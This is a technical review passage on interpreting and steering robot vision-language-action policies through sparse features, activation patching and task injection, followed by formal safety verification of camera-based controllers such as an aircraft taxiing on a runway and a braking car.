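Here d is the feature's direction in the decoder. With α = 0, the edit removes the feature's contribution but keeps everything the SAE failed to reconstruct. On OpenVLA, features chosen by events had the strongest effects, and editing a single one could measurably lower the success rate. In π0.5, editing single features in the vision-language part made little difference, while edits to the action expert made it collapse with nearly any method of choosing active features. If almost any edit breaks the policy, a failure is weak evidence for what the edited feature means.

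### Testing a name by changing the feature

A name that passes MIND's rule describes when a feature is on, but not what it does. For decision concepts, Ahmed and colleagues therefore also clamp the feature, holding it at 1.5 times the highest value it reached during training, and record how the arm moves. On OpenVLA this worked for 12 of 14 concepts. Clamping raised the share of steps in the named direction from at most 25 percent to at least 92 percent. Clamping other features or random directions hardly changed the movement, so the effect doesn't come from just disturbing the network.

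On π0.5, clamping the SAE feature for movement in the positive x direction sent the arm the wrong way, and the share of steps in that direction fell from 36 to 6 percent. The feature had predicted this movement on held-out episodes with a precision above 90 percent. But Ahmed and colleagues calculated the change in activations that would push the arm in the positive x direction, and it pointed partly opposite to the feature. The same was true of linear probes trained with labels, so the SAE is not the cause.

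Ahmed and colleagues say that the name isn't wrong, because the feature still identifies the quantity through which the policy acts. But an engineer who tried to correct the robot by increasing this feature to move the arm forwards along x would move it backwards. Probes can mislead in the same way, since a direction can predict a movement almost perfectly and still have the opposite effect when someone adds it to the activations.

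The clamping test didn't cover state concepts such as "gripper near the bowl". This leaves a gap in the diagnosis of the early grasp, because nobody has shown that this feature affects whether the policy closes the gripper.

Swann and colleagues also changed features in closed loop. When they increased the feature for being above an object, π0.5 hovered over the object without picking it up. When they increased the feature for carrying, the robot skipped the grasp and went straight to the destination. Both results fit the features' names, but many other features with equally clear patterns had little or unpredictable effect.

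### Using named features to explain failures

MIND also uses the named features to detect failures. At each step, it records which features are on, what fraction of recent steps each has been on, and how often each switches. A small model trained on successful and failed episodes turns this record into a score, and MIND raises an alarm if the score stays above a threshold for three frames. On simulated tasks with π0.5, the AUROC was 0.991, compared with 0.988 for the same kind of monitor using the full activations.

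On these tasks, restricting the monitor to named features reduces its accuracy little, if at all. The gap of 0.003 is too small to show that named features detect failures better, because the 95 percent intervals, 0.980 to 1.000 and 0.973 to 0.999, overlap almost completely. MIND did catch 99 percent of failures instead of 95 percent and cut false alarms from 6 to 3 percent, but with 77 failures and 88 successes, that is about three more failures caught and two or three fewer false alarms.

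The AUROC doesn't show whether the features' names are correct. The monitor uses only the features' activity, so swapping all the names would leave the AUROC unchanged. The diagnoses are a better test. MIND ranks the concepts that contributed most to an alarm, and a language model turns the record into a short note. The note gave the right type of failure for 15 of 48 OpenVLA failures, about a third of π0.5's failures in simulation, and 3 of 8 failures on the real stove task. A simple mechanical rule did about as well with the same record. Ahmed and colleagues attribute these results to gaps in their list of concepts, which doesn't cover all the phases that distinguish one failure from another.

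Detection was also much weaker on the real robot, with an AUROC of 0.70 on the stove task and 0.60 on a task with stacking cups. Neither result was clearly better than chance. The operator stopped each failing attempt after about two seconds, which left few frames of failure to learn from. Comparing MIND with other failure detectors does not test whether its names are right.

### Features with more than one dimension

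An SAE feature has a single direction, so it can only be more or less active. Many quantities in robotics don't fit this form. The gripper's position in space needs three numbers, and an SAE may divide it among many features that each cover a small region. *Multi-Dimensional Featurizers Yield Fine-Grained Steering and Data Shaping in Robot Foundation Models* (2026) describes block-sparse featurizers, which give each feature a block of several numbers, usually three:

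$$\hat{x} = \sum_g z_g D_g$$

For each feature g, the block z_g is a row of three numbers, and D_g holds three directions. The encoder keeps the blocks with the largest length and sets the rest to zero. A block's length measures how strongly the feature is present, and its individual numbers give the feature's value, such as the gripper's position. In one VLA in the study, one block represents how far the gripper is open, while an SAE uses a separate feature for each side of the gripper.

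Both methods were trained on the same 52 million token activations. In one test, a robot was told to pick up one object, and features of the noun in the instruction were edited to make it pick up another. The robot put the other object in the basket in 56 of 60 trials with blocks and 45 of 60 with SAE features. The edits used an average of 2.3 blocks or 2.5 SAE features, but each block contains three numbers, so the block edits changed about seven numbers instead of two or three. SAE features did better when the edit changed the model's representation of where the objects were in the image, reproducing 97 percent of the effect of replacing all the relevant activations, against 85 percent for blocks.

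The same study traces a behaviour back to the training data. One block in π0.5 is active when the robot recovers from a failed grasp. It was active in 56 of 81 frames that the researchers labelled as recovery and in none of 25 frames of successful grasps. They used the block to search DROID and found recoveries in 4,866 of 74,604 episodes. They then trained π0.5 on DROID again but left out the loss for the actions in the recovery passages, 1.38 percent of the total.

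To test the new policy, they closed the gripper by hand before a grasp and timed how long the robot took to reopen it. The average rose from 3.1 to 12.9 seconds. Leaving out a similar number of random actions raised it to only 4.3 seconds, and leaving out actions chosen by an influence method based on CUPID raised it to 5.7. The new policy still succeeded in all 20 ordinary trials. These times come from the paper's table, which lists 15 trials per method. The paper's text instead describes five trials and a rise from 1.9 to 14.3 seconds.

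In both versions, a small part of the data has a large effect, and the comparison with random actions suggests that the block picked out the right passages. But the researchers trained only one policy with each method, so they can't tell how much the times would vary if they repeated the training. They also claim in the abstract that masking these actions is enough to remove the recovery behaviour, but in their measurements the robot still reopens its gripper after about 13 seconds.

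## Which internal states cause the robot's actions

A policy may not use everything that a probe or a sparse autoencoder (SAE) finds in its activations, so researchers change the activations to see which ones cause a movement. In activation patching, they copy activations from one run into another. In steering, they set or shift chosen activations to get a particular behaviour, such as moving the arm more slowly.

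### Activation patching and a cheaper estimate

Activation patching needs two inputs that differ in one respect, for example the same camera images with "put the soup in the basket" and with "put the milk in the basket". The researcher then takes these steps:

1. Run the network on the original input and save the activations of every layer.
2. Run it on the changed input and measure the output.
3. Run it on the changed input again, but replace the activations at one layer with the saved ones and let the later layers compute as usual.
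4. Compare the second and third outputs, then repeat the third step for the next layer.

The effect of layer ℓ is

$$\mathrm{AcP}(\ell) = M\left(a_\ell \leftarrow a_\ell^{\text{clean}}\right) - M\left(a_\ell^{\text{corrupt}}\right)$$

where "clean" refers to the original input and "corrupt" to the changed one. M is a number that summarises the output, such as its error compared with the operator's movement. Suppose the error is 0.10 with the soup instruction and 0.50 with the milk instruction. If patching layer 3 brings it down to 0.20, the effect is −0.30, and the patch has undone three quarters of the change. If patching layer 10 has no effect, the difference between the two sentences may still reach the output by another route.

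Every layer and token position needs its own run. For 18 layers and 50 action tokens, that makes 900 runs per example. Attribution patching estimates all the effects from two forward passes and one backward pass, which computes gradients:

$$\mathrm{AP}(\ell) \approx \left(a_\ell^{\text{clean}} - a_\ell^{\text{corrupt}}\right)^{\top} \nabla_{a_\ell^{\text{corrupt}}} M$$

It multiplies the difference between the two activations by the slope of M in the corrupted run. This is exact only if M changes linearly between them. For example, suppose M is the square of a single activation that is 2 in the corrupted run and 0 in the clean one. The slope is 4, so the estimate is (0 − 2) × 4 = −8, but the real change is −4.

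### How π0.5 and GR00T respond to changed instructions

Wulff and Cangelosi used both methods on π0.5 and GR00T N1.7, with 10,000 time steps from the LIBERO-10 recordings. They kept the images the same and changed the instruction in five ways: substituting a synonym, a more general word ("fruit" for "apple"), the opposite direction ("right" for "left") or the name of an object that appears in no LIBERO scene, or deleting the whole instruction. They patched each layer of the action expert just after its attention step, where information from the instruction enters.

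Attribution patching and activation patching agreed closely on GR00T, with a correlation of 0.946, but on π0.5 the correlation was 0.089, statistically indistinguishable from zero. With reversed directions, the methods even disagreed about the sign. In four layers of π0.5, attribution patching predicted almost no change, but patching in the original activations clearly lowered the error. An engineer who used only attribution patching on π0.5 because it takes less compute could therefore look in the wrong layers.

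Both models reacted strongly to reversed directions and to an empty instruction, and comparatively little to more general words or absent objects. In GR00T, the effects were mostly in the first ten or so layers. In π0.5, they appeared in the earliest layers and some later ones. Wulff and Cangelosi also report that verbs mattered more to π0.5 and nouns more to GR00T. The result for π0.5 is tentative because it comes from attribution patching, and they ran activation patching on only some of the layers.

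Their explanation of the late layers has a problem too. By their formula, a negative effect means that the original activations lower the error, as one would expect. But they treat negative values in the late layers as an anomaly. They suggest that the network may be compensating for the changed instruction, so that the change sometimes improves the prediction, but that would produce positive values.

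In GR00T, reversing a direction had some of the largest effects on the action but hardly changed the overall pattern of activations in each layer. Someone looking only for large changes in the activations would have missed the direction's influence.

These results don't show that the models understand the words, because Wulff and Cangelosi compared every prediction with the movement in the original recording. If "left" becomes "right", a policy gets a large error whether it correctly aims for the right-hand plate or is merely confused by the new word. The noun results give some reason to doubt that GR00T understands the words. Naming an absent object had almost the same effect as using a synonym, although a model that used the noun's meaning should react much more to the absent object. To test understanding, Wulff and Cangelosi propose closed-loop rollouts or new target movements that match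 the changed instruction.

### Injecting one task into another

Grant and colleagues extended patching to whole rollouts. They recorded a policy's activations H during a successful run of task A. Then they placed the policy in the scene for task B, usually with B's instruction, and overwrote its activations at every time step t:

$$H_t^{B,(\ell)} \leftarrow H_t^{A,(\ell)}$$

These injections ran in closed loop. Across all their experiments, the team ran more than 420,000 rollouts with six policies, nearly all in simulation.

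To score an injected run, they compared the direction of its actions with those from ordinary runs of A and B. The measure is cosine similarity, which is 1 for the same direction and 0 for directions at right angles. If the similarity is 0.9 to A and 0.3 to B, the action counts as following A. If the two similarities differ by 0.05 or less, it counts as a tie, and the main figures leave ties out. (The paper's formula counts time steps, but it reports the result for π0.5 as a share of episodes.)

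| Policy | Episodes | Followed A, without ties | Followed A, with ties included | Success at B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| π0.5 | 1,968 | 99.6% | 99.6% | 2.6% |
| OpenVLA-OFT | 1,079 | 96.4% | 77.9% | 5.0% |
| X-VLA | 3,150 | 99.8% | 52.8% | 0% |
| GR00T N1.5 | 270 | 57.0% | 6.7% | 0% |
| SmolVLA | 720 | 52.1% | 52.1% | 0% |

Ties hardly affect the result for π0.5 but determine the result for X-VLA. The figures with ties for X-VLA and GR00T are based on fewer episodes and on the gripper's velocity instead of the commanded action. With the commanded action, X-VLA's figure drops further, to 39.5 percent. In ACT, the sixth policy, the injection didn't change the actions, so the test provides no evidence either way.

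Grant and colleagues attribute SmolVLA's lower figure to the way its layers alternate between attending to the vision-language model and attending to the actions. But the injection was also weaker in SmolVLA, where it replaced only what one part of a layer adds. In the other VLAs, it replaced the layer's full output. The table therefore can't show how much of the difference comes from the architecture.

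An experiment like this needs two controls, one with no injection and one that injects a random direction of the same size. The second is needed because any large disturbance might make a policy fall back on a movement it learned in training. Without any injection, π0.5 almost never followed A. With random directions, it was closer to A in 45.5 percent of 200 episodes, about what chance would give. The effect therefore depends on what the injected activations contain.

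The team repeated the test on a UR10e, an industrial arm, with a π0.5 fine-tuned on seven tasks. In one task the arm puts a soft toy in a bowl, and in another it stacks two blocks. The table shows how often the arm carried out the task that the injected activations came from:

| Injected activations | Blocks task injected, told to move the toy | Toy task injected, told to stack the blocks |
|---|---|---|
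| From the other task | 26 of 26 | 18 of 26 |
| Random direction of the same size | 0 of 25 | 1 of 23 |
| None | 0 of 24 | 0 of 25 |

In the eight remaining toy trials, the arm also reached for the toy first but failed to grasp it. The team then moved the object from task A by 10 to 15 centimetres before injecting A's activations. In all 50 trials, the gripper went to where the object had stood during the recording. If another block was there, it picked that block up.

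Grant and colleagues conclude that VLAs learn "coordinate-bound motor programs", movements tied to fixed places in the workspace instead of to the objects the cameras show.

### Would the arm have replayed the movement anyway?

For π0.5, the injection experiments don't support that conclusion, because the injection leaves the policy no way to respond to scene B. The team overwrote the activations in the last two of the action expert's 18 layers (layers 16 and 17, counting from 0) at all 50 action positions. After that, the network only converts the activations into a direction for the flow-matching step, so nothing the earlier layers computed about scene B can affect the action.

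In an ordinary run of A, the flow-matching steps add up to the difference between the final action a_A and the starting noise ε_A. If the injection supplies all the steps in a run that starts with noise ε_B, the new action is

$$a = \varepsilon_B + (a_A - \varepsilon_A) = a_A + (\varepsilon_B - \varepsilon_A)$$

With the same starting noise, the last term disappears and the policy outputs exactly A's action. Grant and colleagues give this formula and confirmed the exact match in simulation. On the real arm, they reused the noise from the recording, so the experiment was much like playing back a log of motor commands. A policy that tracks objects perfectly would also have gone to the old location in all 50 trials.

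The random-direction control shows only that the action depends on the contents of the last two layers, which is true of any policy built this way, so it doesn't resolve this objection.

Another test mixed A's activations with the current ones, giving A's a weight of α. The arm followed A in 4 of 35 episodes at α = 0.25 and in 34 at α = 0.5. The mixing happens twice, once in each layer, which could explain why an equal mix favours A so strongly. If layer 17 mostly passes on what it receives from layer 16, the current scene's share is about (1 − α)², or 56 percent at α = 0.25 and 25 percent at α = 0.5. A's share would then pass half between those two values, which is where the behaviour changed.

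The override rate is also a loose measure of whether the arm repeats A's path. When the team injected A's activations in shuffled order, 87 percent of episodes still counted as following A, even though changing the order of a movement's steps makes it a different movement. The team also compared the shapes of whole paths, and found the path was closer to A's in 91 percent of episodes on LIBERO's goal suite, 86 percent on the spatial suite and 46 percent on the long tasks. They attributed the 46 percent to injected runs ending early.

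The published rates for OpenVLA-OFT can't settle the question, although they seem to offer stronger evidence because the injections also covered early layers. In separate episodes, the team injected at layer 0, 8, 16, 24, the last layer or all of them. This model processes images, words and actions in a single stack, so if an injection covers every token, the later layers receive nothing from scene B, however early it happens. The method covers every token unless the two inputs differ in length, in which case it overwrites only the action positions. The published rates combine both cases and all the layers.

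The UR10e trials provide some evidence against fixed coordinates. When the team moved the object 10 to 15 centimetres without injecting anything, π0.5 still reached it, at least on the task pair they tested.

The evidence for remembered positions comes mainly from ordinary rollouts, such as the LIBERO-PRO results. Grant and colleagues add an example from one of the long LIBERO tasks, where π0.5 failed in all 25 starting layouts in one series but succeeded in 23 of 25 and 20 of 25 in the neighbouring series. π0.5 is clearly weak on particular layouts, but these results don't show where in the network the weakness lies.

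A better test would change the goal early in the network, leave the later layers free to use the current images, and then move the object. If the gripper still went to where the object had been, the policy itself would be relying on a remembered position.

### Where the instruction takes effect

Grant and colleagues did the first half of that test. In LIBERO's goal suite, all ten tasks share one scene, so the policy needs the instruction to know what to do. They replaced the instruction with meaningless filler of the same length and tried to restore the chosen goal by editing the activations in the part of the network that processes language. For π0.5 and SmolVLA, the edit in the table copies in the average activations from runs with the true instruction. For the others, it adds the average difference between the true instruction and the filler. The figures are successes at the chosen task:

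| Condition | π0.5 | SmolVLA | X-VLA | GR00T N1.5 | OpenVLA-OFT |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| True instruction | 139 of 150 | 46 of 50 | 86 of 90 | 91 of 100 | 30 of 30 |
| Filler | 12 of 150 | 0 of 50 | 2 of 90 | 3 of 100 | 6 of 30 |
| Filler plus edit | 137 of 150 | 44 of 50 | 50 of 90 | 93 of 100 | 8 of 30 |
| Filler plus random edit of equal size | 6 of 150 | 0 of 150 | 3 of 90 | 10 of 100 | 6 of 30 |

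SmolVLA's tasks came from the object suite. In π0.5, adding a single direction at layer 2 of the vision-language model produced 113 successes in 150 episodes, while an edit taken from a different task produced 2. The team had first tried layers 9 and 13 without success, so π0.5 apparently uses the instruction in its early layers.

This is much stronger evidence than the injections at the end of the action expert, because the policy still has to produce the movement from the current images. In four of the five VLAs, the edited activations cause the choice of task. The edit had no effect on OpenVLA-OFT, but its results with the filler clearly show that it needs the instruction. The experiment doesn't test whether an edit can override a competing instruction. It also can't settle the dispute about coordinates, because the objects stayed in their usual places.

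How much a policy's success depends on the instruction varies with the scene and the model. With an empty instruction, OpenVLA-OFT succeeded in 96 percent of episodes on the object suite, where the task can be inferred from the scene, and in 12 percent on the goal suite. For π0.5, the figures were 32 and 6 percent. Yet a probe on the late layers classified the type of instruction given to each VLA with over 99 percent accuracy. OpenVLA-OFT's activations therefore contain information about the instruction even where its behaviour hardly depends on it.

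Wulff and Cangelosi interpret Grant and colleagues' results as showing that fine-tuned VLAs are effectively vision-only. They base this partly on a test in which π0.5 received an empty instruction on the goal suite. Success rose from 6 to 80 percent when Grant and colleagues injected vision-language activations from a normal run. But the policy had the correct instruction in the normal run, so the injected activations could contain it, and the result doesn't show that images alone were enough.

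The instruction seems to select one of the tasks learned in training, with its exact wording mattering less. When told not to do a task, π0.5 did it anyway in 29 of 30 episodes. Changing only the object's name in the instruction had no statistically significant effect on where the gripper ended up.

### Averaged activations break the policy

Like Jin and colleagues, Grant and colleagues replaced a layer's activations with an SAE's reconstruction while the policy ran. They tested every layer of π0.5's action expert on all four LIBERO suites. Average success was 89.9 percent without the SAE and 81.3 percent when the SAE processed each token separately. It fell to 3.3 percent when the SAE processed the average of the 50 action tokens, even though the reconstruction error was small.

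The 50 tokens represent 50 successive moments of the movement. Writing the same average into all of them removes the differences between approaching an object, gripping it and lifting it. Some policies don't depend on those differences. SmolVLA did equally well with both kinds of SAE, and X-VLA did better with averages (80 versus 51 percent).

The failure depends partly on how the tester writes the SAE's output back into the policy. Adding only the SAE's edit to the original activations, instead of replacing them, preserves the details that the SAE misses. In small tests of this method, success with averaged SAEs rose from 0 to 73 percent for OpenVLA-OFT and from 2 to 82 percent for GR00T. The team has no such result for π0.5, so the collapse shows only that averages can't replace π0.5's activations. The features that Swann and colleagues found in averaged activations could still be meaningful.

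### Steering speed and height

Steering uses the same kind of access to produce a behaviour the engineer wants. Häon, Stocking and colleagues (2025), in *Mechanistic Interpretability for Steering Vision-Language-Action Models*, steered two VLAs without training an SAE. They used the feed-forward part of each transformer layer, which outputs a weighted sum of fixed vectors:

$$\mathrm{FFN}(x) = \sum_i f_i(x)\, w_i$$

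The weights fᵢ depend on the input x, but the vectors wᵢ do not. Each vector makes some words in the model's vocabulary more likely, so a researcher can list the words it promotes most. One vector's list includes "slow", "slowest" and "calm". To steer the robot, the program holds the weights of a few such vectors at a constant value α.

In simulation, steering OpenVLA with "fast" vectors moved its gripper 28 percent further on average than steering with "slow" vectors. Steering with "up" vectors moved the gripper much more when the vectors came from all layers or only the late layers than when they came from only the early layers. The researchers measured this movement along the y axis but don't say whether that axis is vertical.

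They then fine-tuned π0-FAST, a version of π0 that outputs actions as tokens, on a real UR5 arm. Operators had recorded one task at three heights and another at three speeds, without mentioning height or speed in the instructions. The team steered with six vectors at a time and ran each condition ten times. Steering toward "low" produced the lowest paths and steering toward "slow" produced the smallest movements, while steering with six random vectors made little difference. Adding words such as "low" to the instruction had less effect than steering. But steering toward "high" and "fast" gave about the same results as no steering, perhaps because the policy's unsteered movements were already near the high and fast ends of its range.

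To compare all conditions of the speed test on the same images, Häon and colleagues computed the steered actions but had the robot carry out only the unsteered ones, so steering was not tested in closed loop. The result shows that steering reduced the movements π0-FAST generated, but not whether a steered arm would finish the task more slowly, or finish it at all.

Buurmeijer and colleagues make the smallest change that brings a probe's reading into a chosen range. If the probe reads ξ̂ = Wᵀx + b from the averaged activations x, and the reading is above the upper limit ξ_max, their program adds

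$$u = (\xi_{\max} - \hat\xi)\,\frac{W}{\lVert W \rVert^2}$$

to every token. For W = (3, 4), a reading of 12 and a limit of 7, u is −5 × (3, 4)/25, or (−0.6, −0.8). This lowers the reading by 1.8 + 3.2 = 5, exactly to the limit. If the reading is already within the range, nothing changes. They report that this helped π0.5 keep within set limits in simulation and on a real arm without losing task performance, and that it added only about 1 percent to the computing time.

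Steering can also be used to improve task success. COAST, by Miao and colleagues (2026), pushes one layer's activations towards a pattern found in successful rollouts, as Grant and colleagues describe it. It raised success in π0.5, π0-FAST and GR00T N1.5. Wulff and Cangelosi take this to mean that the policies contain useful information they don't normally act on.

### What successful steering proves

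If steering works in closed loop and random changes of equal size don't, then changing the steered activations is enough to change the behaviour in the tested scenes. A probe can't establish this. But the policy may not normally control the behaviour this way, because steering often pushes activations to values they rarely or never reach without it.

To find out whether π0-FAST normally slows down through its "slow" vectors, researchers would first check that the vectors' weights rise when the arm slows without steering. They would then keep those weights low at those moments and see whether the arm still slows. If it does, the policy may have another way of producing the same movement. Such alternatives seem to be common. In the tests by Grant and colleagues, removing a single SAE feature had no effect on success in 28 to 92 percent of cases, depending on the policy.

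Steering also doesn't guarantee that the robot will stay within a limit. The formula that Buurmeijer and colleagues use keeps the probe's reading in range, but the actual movement depends on how the rest of the network responds. When Ahmed and colleagues increased a feature that accurately predicted movement in one direction, π0.5 moved the other way. An engineer who needs to limit the gripper's speed should therefore measure and limit the speed itself.

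## Proving that a controller stays safe

Unlike a test, a proof can rule out even a collision that would happen once in a million runs, as long as its assumptions hold. Researchers have so far produced such proofs only for small networks and simple tasks. The main examples are an aircraft that steers along a runway and a car that brakes for an obstacle.

### What a proof needs

A proof about a camera-based controller has four ingredients:

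- a property, which states exactly what must or must not happen
- a model of the robot's motion, which gives the next state for each state and action
- a model of the camera, which gives the images that are possible in each state
- a network small enough for a program to bound its output over a whole range of inputs

Cai, Fan and Bak (2024), in *Scalable Surrogate Verification of Image-based Neural Network Control Systems*, put these together for emergency braking. A car approaches a stopped vehicle, and its state consists of the distance d to that vehicle and its own speed v. Twenty times a second, one network estimates the distance from a camera image of 32 by 32 pixels. A second network turns that estimate and the car's true speed into a braking command u between 0 and 1. In metres and seconds, the next state is

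$$d' = d - 0.05\,v, \qquad v' = v - 0.05\,(2.53 + 5.40\,u)$$

In *Stochastic World Models for Verifying Vision-Based Neural Feedback Systems*, Akinwande, Kochenderfer and Barrett (2026) read the constants from the released model. The car slows at 2.53 m/s² without braking and at 7.93 m/s² under full braking.

An avoid property requires that the system never enters a set A of unsafe states. A reach property requires that every run enters a set G of goal states in time. If X_t is the set of states the system can be in after t steps, the avoid property is

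$$X_t \cap A = \emptyset \quad \text{for every } t = 0, 1, \dots, T$$

For the car, A contains every state with d ≤ 0 and G contains every state with v ≤ 0, so the car has to stop before it hits the obstacle. T is 238 steps, or about 12 seconds.

### Bounding a small network by hand

The distance and speed can take infinitely many values, so no number of test runs covers them all. A verifier, the program that carries out the proof, instead computes limits that the network's output cannot exceed for any input in a given range. A network with one input and two units is enough to show how:

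$$y = \mathrm{ReLU}(x - 1.5) + \mathrm{ReLU}(1.5 - x)$$

If x lies between 1 and 2, both x − 1.5 and 1.5 − x lie between −0.5 and 0.5. ReLU sets negative values to zero, so each unit's output lies between 0 and 0.5. Interval arithmetic adds these two ranges, which gives a range of 0 to 1 for y. The true range is 0 to 0.5, because the two units are never positive at the same time. The computed range is too wide because interval arithmetic adds the ranges as if the units had separate inputs.

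The wide range is still sound, meaning it contains every possible output, but it may be too wide to be useful. Suppose we want to prove that y stays below 0.6. This is true, but a range of 0 to 1 cannot confirm it. A failed proof therefore doesn't show that a controller is unsafe.

Splitting the input at 1.5 solves the problem. For x between 1 and 1.5, the first ReLU is always 0 and the second lies between 0 and 0.5. For x between 1.5 and 2, the first lies between 0 and 0.5 and the second is always 0. Both halves give 0 to 0.5, which is the true range.

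Branch and bound automates this. The verifier splits the input range, bounds each part, sets aside the parts where the property holds and splits the rest again. It can also split on a ReLU unit, treating the on and off cases separately. If it finds an input that breaks the property, the property is false. For example, x = 1 is a counterexample to "y stays below 0.4" because it gives y = 0.5.

Linear bounds often need fewer splits because they keep track of how each unit depends on the input. If the input z of a ReLU lies between a negative number l and a positive number u, then

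$$\alpha z \;\le\; \mathrm{ReLU}(z) \;\le\; \frac{u\,(z - l)}{u - l}$$

for any slope α between 0 and 1. In the example, l is −0.5 and u is 0.5, so the upper line is 0.5z + 0.25. Adding the upper lines of the two units gives 0.5(x − 1.5) + 0.25 + 0.5(1.5 − x) + 0.25. The x cancels, leaving exactly 0.5. With α = 0, the lower limit is 0, so linear bounds find the true range without any split. In a larger network, each line leaves a small gap, and the gaps add up from layer to layer. Verifiers therefore also tune the slopes and split where that isn't enough.

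Tighter bounds take longer to compute. Geng, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Action-Guided Reachability for Deterministic World Models of Vision-Based Systems*, compared four methods on a simulated cart that balances a pole. The controller sees images of 96 by 96 pixels, and the property is that the pole stays within 12 degrees of upright for 20 steps. Each method bounded the safety margin from the same ten sets of starting states:

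| Method | Average width of the bound | Time per starting set |
|---|---|---|
| Interval arithmetic | 0.695 | 0.07 seconds |
| Linear bounds, faster version | 0.013 | 0.8 seconds |
| Linear bounds, slower version | 0.010 | 53 seconds |
| Star sets, a more detailed description of the possible values | 0.010 | 894 seconds |

Geng and colleagues use the faster linear bounds because certifying a whole range of starting states takes thousands of such calculations.

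### From one step to a whole run

A proof about braking has to cover up to 238 steps of the car's motion. Forward reachability starts from a set of states and bounds the images the camera could produce there, then the braking commands those images could lead to, and then the next states. It repeats this from the new set. The result contains the reachable set, which is all the states the car can get into within the given time.

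Suppose the car starts between 30 and 30.6 metres from the obstacle at 15 to 15.3 metres per second, and the verifier finds that u lies between 0.4 and 0.6. After one step, the distance lies between 29.235 and 29.85 metres and the speed between 14.71 and 15.07 metres per second. The range of speeds has grown from 0.30 to about 0.35.

The new box also contains states the car can't be in. To get as close as 29.235 metres, the car must have started at 15.3 metres per second, but to slow to 14.71, it must have started at 15. The box still includes a car at 29.235 metres moving at 14.71 metres per second, and the next step starts from the whole box, so these errors build up over a run. To reduce them, a verifier can treat several steps as one calculation, known as symbolic analysis or unrolling, which preserves the relation between distance and speed for longer.

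Backward reachability starts from a collision and works out which earlier states could lead to it in the remaining time. The verifier then checks that the car can't be in any of them. Akinwande and colleagues combine the two directions by computing forward from the start and backward from the collision to the same intermediate step. If the two sets don't overlap, the car is safe. This can succeed where a purely forward calculation fails because its set of possible states has grown too large by the end.

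### Why images are the obstacle

An engineer can write down the range of inputs for a controller that receives distance and speed as numbers, but not for one that receives camera images. As Katz, Corso and colleagues (2021) point out in *Verification of Image-based Neural Network Controllers Using Generative Models*, specifying the possible inputs from an aircraft's camera would require defining every array of pixels that looks like a runway.

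Earlier work mostly proved that a network's output changes little when each pixel changes by a small amount. These proofs cover noise but not ordinary changes in a scene. Estornell, Jung and Everett (2025), in *Verification of Visual Controllers via Compositional Geometric Transformations*, note that a slight turn of the camera can change every pixel. A per-pixel limit wide enough to allow for such a turn would be too loose to prove anything.

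A perception surrogate is a model that generates the camera images for each state, so that a verifier can reason about what the controller may see. It computes an image g(s, z) from the state s and a few latents z, numbers that account for differences between images taken in the same state. The images that the proof covers in state s are then

$$g(s, Z) = \{\, g(s, z) : z \in Z \,\}$$

where Z is a range for each latent. Connecting the surrogate to the controller gives one larger network that takes the state and the latents and outputs an action. It has only a handful of inputs, so the verifier can bound it over ranges of distance and speed. The pixels are still there as intermediate values, however, and they still loosen the bounds. In the tests by Geng and colleagues, the image and controller networks caused 67 to 78 percent of the excess width on average, and the equations of motion caused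 the rest.

### An aircraft on a runway

Katz and colleagues were the first in this line of work to use a learned surrogate. Their controller steers a small aircraft using images from a camera on its wing. A network estimates the aircraft's distance from the centre line and its heading error, and a fixed formula turns these estimates into a steering angle.

Katz and colleagues trained the surrogate, a generative adversarial network (GAN), on 10,000 images from a flight simulator, each reduced to 8 by 16 grey pixels. In a GAN, a generator learns to produce images that a second network mistakes for training images, while the second network learns to distinguish the two. Because the verifier could handle only simple layers, they then trained a smaller, simpler network to copy the generator's images.

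The proof divides the aircraft's states into 16,384 cells and bounds the steering angle in each. It shows that an aircraft starting anywhere on the runway stays on it if its heading is reasonably straight. If the heading error is below 10 degrees, the aircraft also settles near the centre line within 16 seconds.

In early results, the generator often produced flawed images when a latent was near the end of its range, so Katz and colleagues narrowed the range from ±1 to ±0.8. That was reasonable, but it means the proof covers a set of images that people adjusted after seeing the results. To check how well the generator covers the training images, they computed the distance from each one to the nearest image the generator can produce. The training images all came from one 200-metre stretch of one runway, and this check can't measure how well the generator covers other weather or times of day,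 which they left to future work.

Cai and colleagues tightened the bounds by including the equations of motion in the network's bound calculation, and they also unroll two steps at a time. The earlier method bounded the state and the steering separately, so it lost the connection between them. For example, if an offset lies between 1 and 2 and the controller always removes half of it, the new offset lies between 0.5 and 1. If the correction is instead treated as any value between 0.5 and 1, regardless of the offset, subtracting it gives a range of 0 to 1.5, which is three times as wide.

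With both changes, the set of states in which the aircraft ends up shrank from 661 cells to 240. Unrolling two steps at a time took 3,955 hours of computing, compared with about 51 hours for one step at a time.

### The braking benchmark

For the car, Cai and colleagues divided distances up to 60 metres and speeds up to 30 metres per second into 10,000 cells, each 0.6 metres by 0.3 metres per second. They ran 5,000 simulations from each cell and found collisions in 3,463 cells. They then tried to prove that the other cells were safe.

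Analysing one step at a time didn't prove any cell safe, not even the one where the car is 60 metres from the obstacle and almost standing still. In that cell, the car moves at most 1.5 centimetres per step and stops within three steps. But the method rounds its result up to whole cells after every step. If the car could move even 1.5 centimetres into the next cell, the method counts that entire cell as reachable, at any speed up to 0.3 metres per second. Repeated rounding extends the reachable cells all the way to the obstacle. Unrolling two steps proved 384 cells safe, and unrolling three proved 2,669, which left 3,868 undecided.

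A slower controller was easier to verify. When Cai and colleagues let it act 10 times a second instead of 20, the undecided share fell from 38.7 to 7.4 percent because the method had to round less often. The number of cells with collisions rose by 1.7 percent, so they could prove more about a slightly worse controller. The proven share is therefore a poor way to compare the safety of two controllers.

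Akinwande and colleagues settled the remaining cells of the 20-hertz version, using the same GAN as the surrogate. They first searched each cell for collisions by simulation. Where they found none, they applied forward reachability, then tuned and split the bounds, then unrolled several steps, and finally added backward reachability:

| Surrogate images and verifier | Proven safe | Collision found | Undecided |
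|---|---|---|---|
| Grey, Cai and colleagues | 2,669 | 3,463 | 3,868 |
| Grey, Akinwande and colleagues | 6,536 | 3,464 | 0 |
| Colour, Akinwande and colleagues | 4,677 | 3,498 | 1,825 |

Backward reachability settled 3,774 of the 6,536 grey cells, and forward reachability settled 2,208. Tuning and splitting settled another 551. Unrolling settled only three, and Akinwande and colleagues don't yet know why it helped so little.

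The grey benchmark took 1,043 GPU-hours, about 1,030 of them on cells that the earlier method had left undecided. Akinwande and colleagues compare this with 374 GPU-hours for the earlier method, but the two totals aren't comparable because Cai and colleagues give the 374 figure for the 10-hertz controller and added up times from machines of different speeds.

Most of the 3,464 cells with collisions are not due to flaws in the network. Even under full braking, a car at speed v needs about v²/(2 × 7.93) metres to stop, which is 57 metres at 30 metres per second. By this formula, no controller could stop the car in time from nearly a third of the grid. A cell counts as unsafe if even one run from it ends in a collision, so some of these cells also contain safe states.

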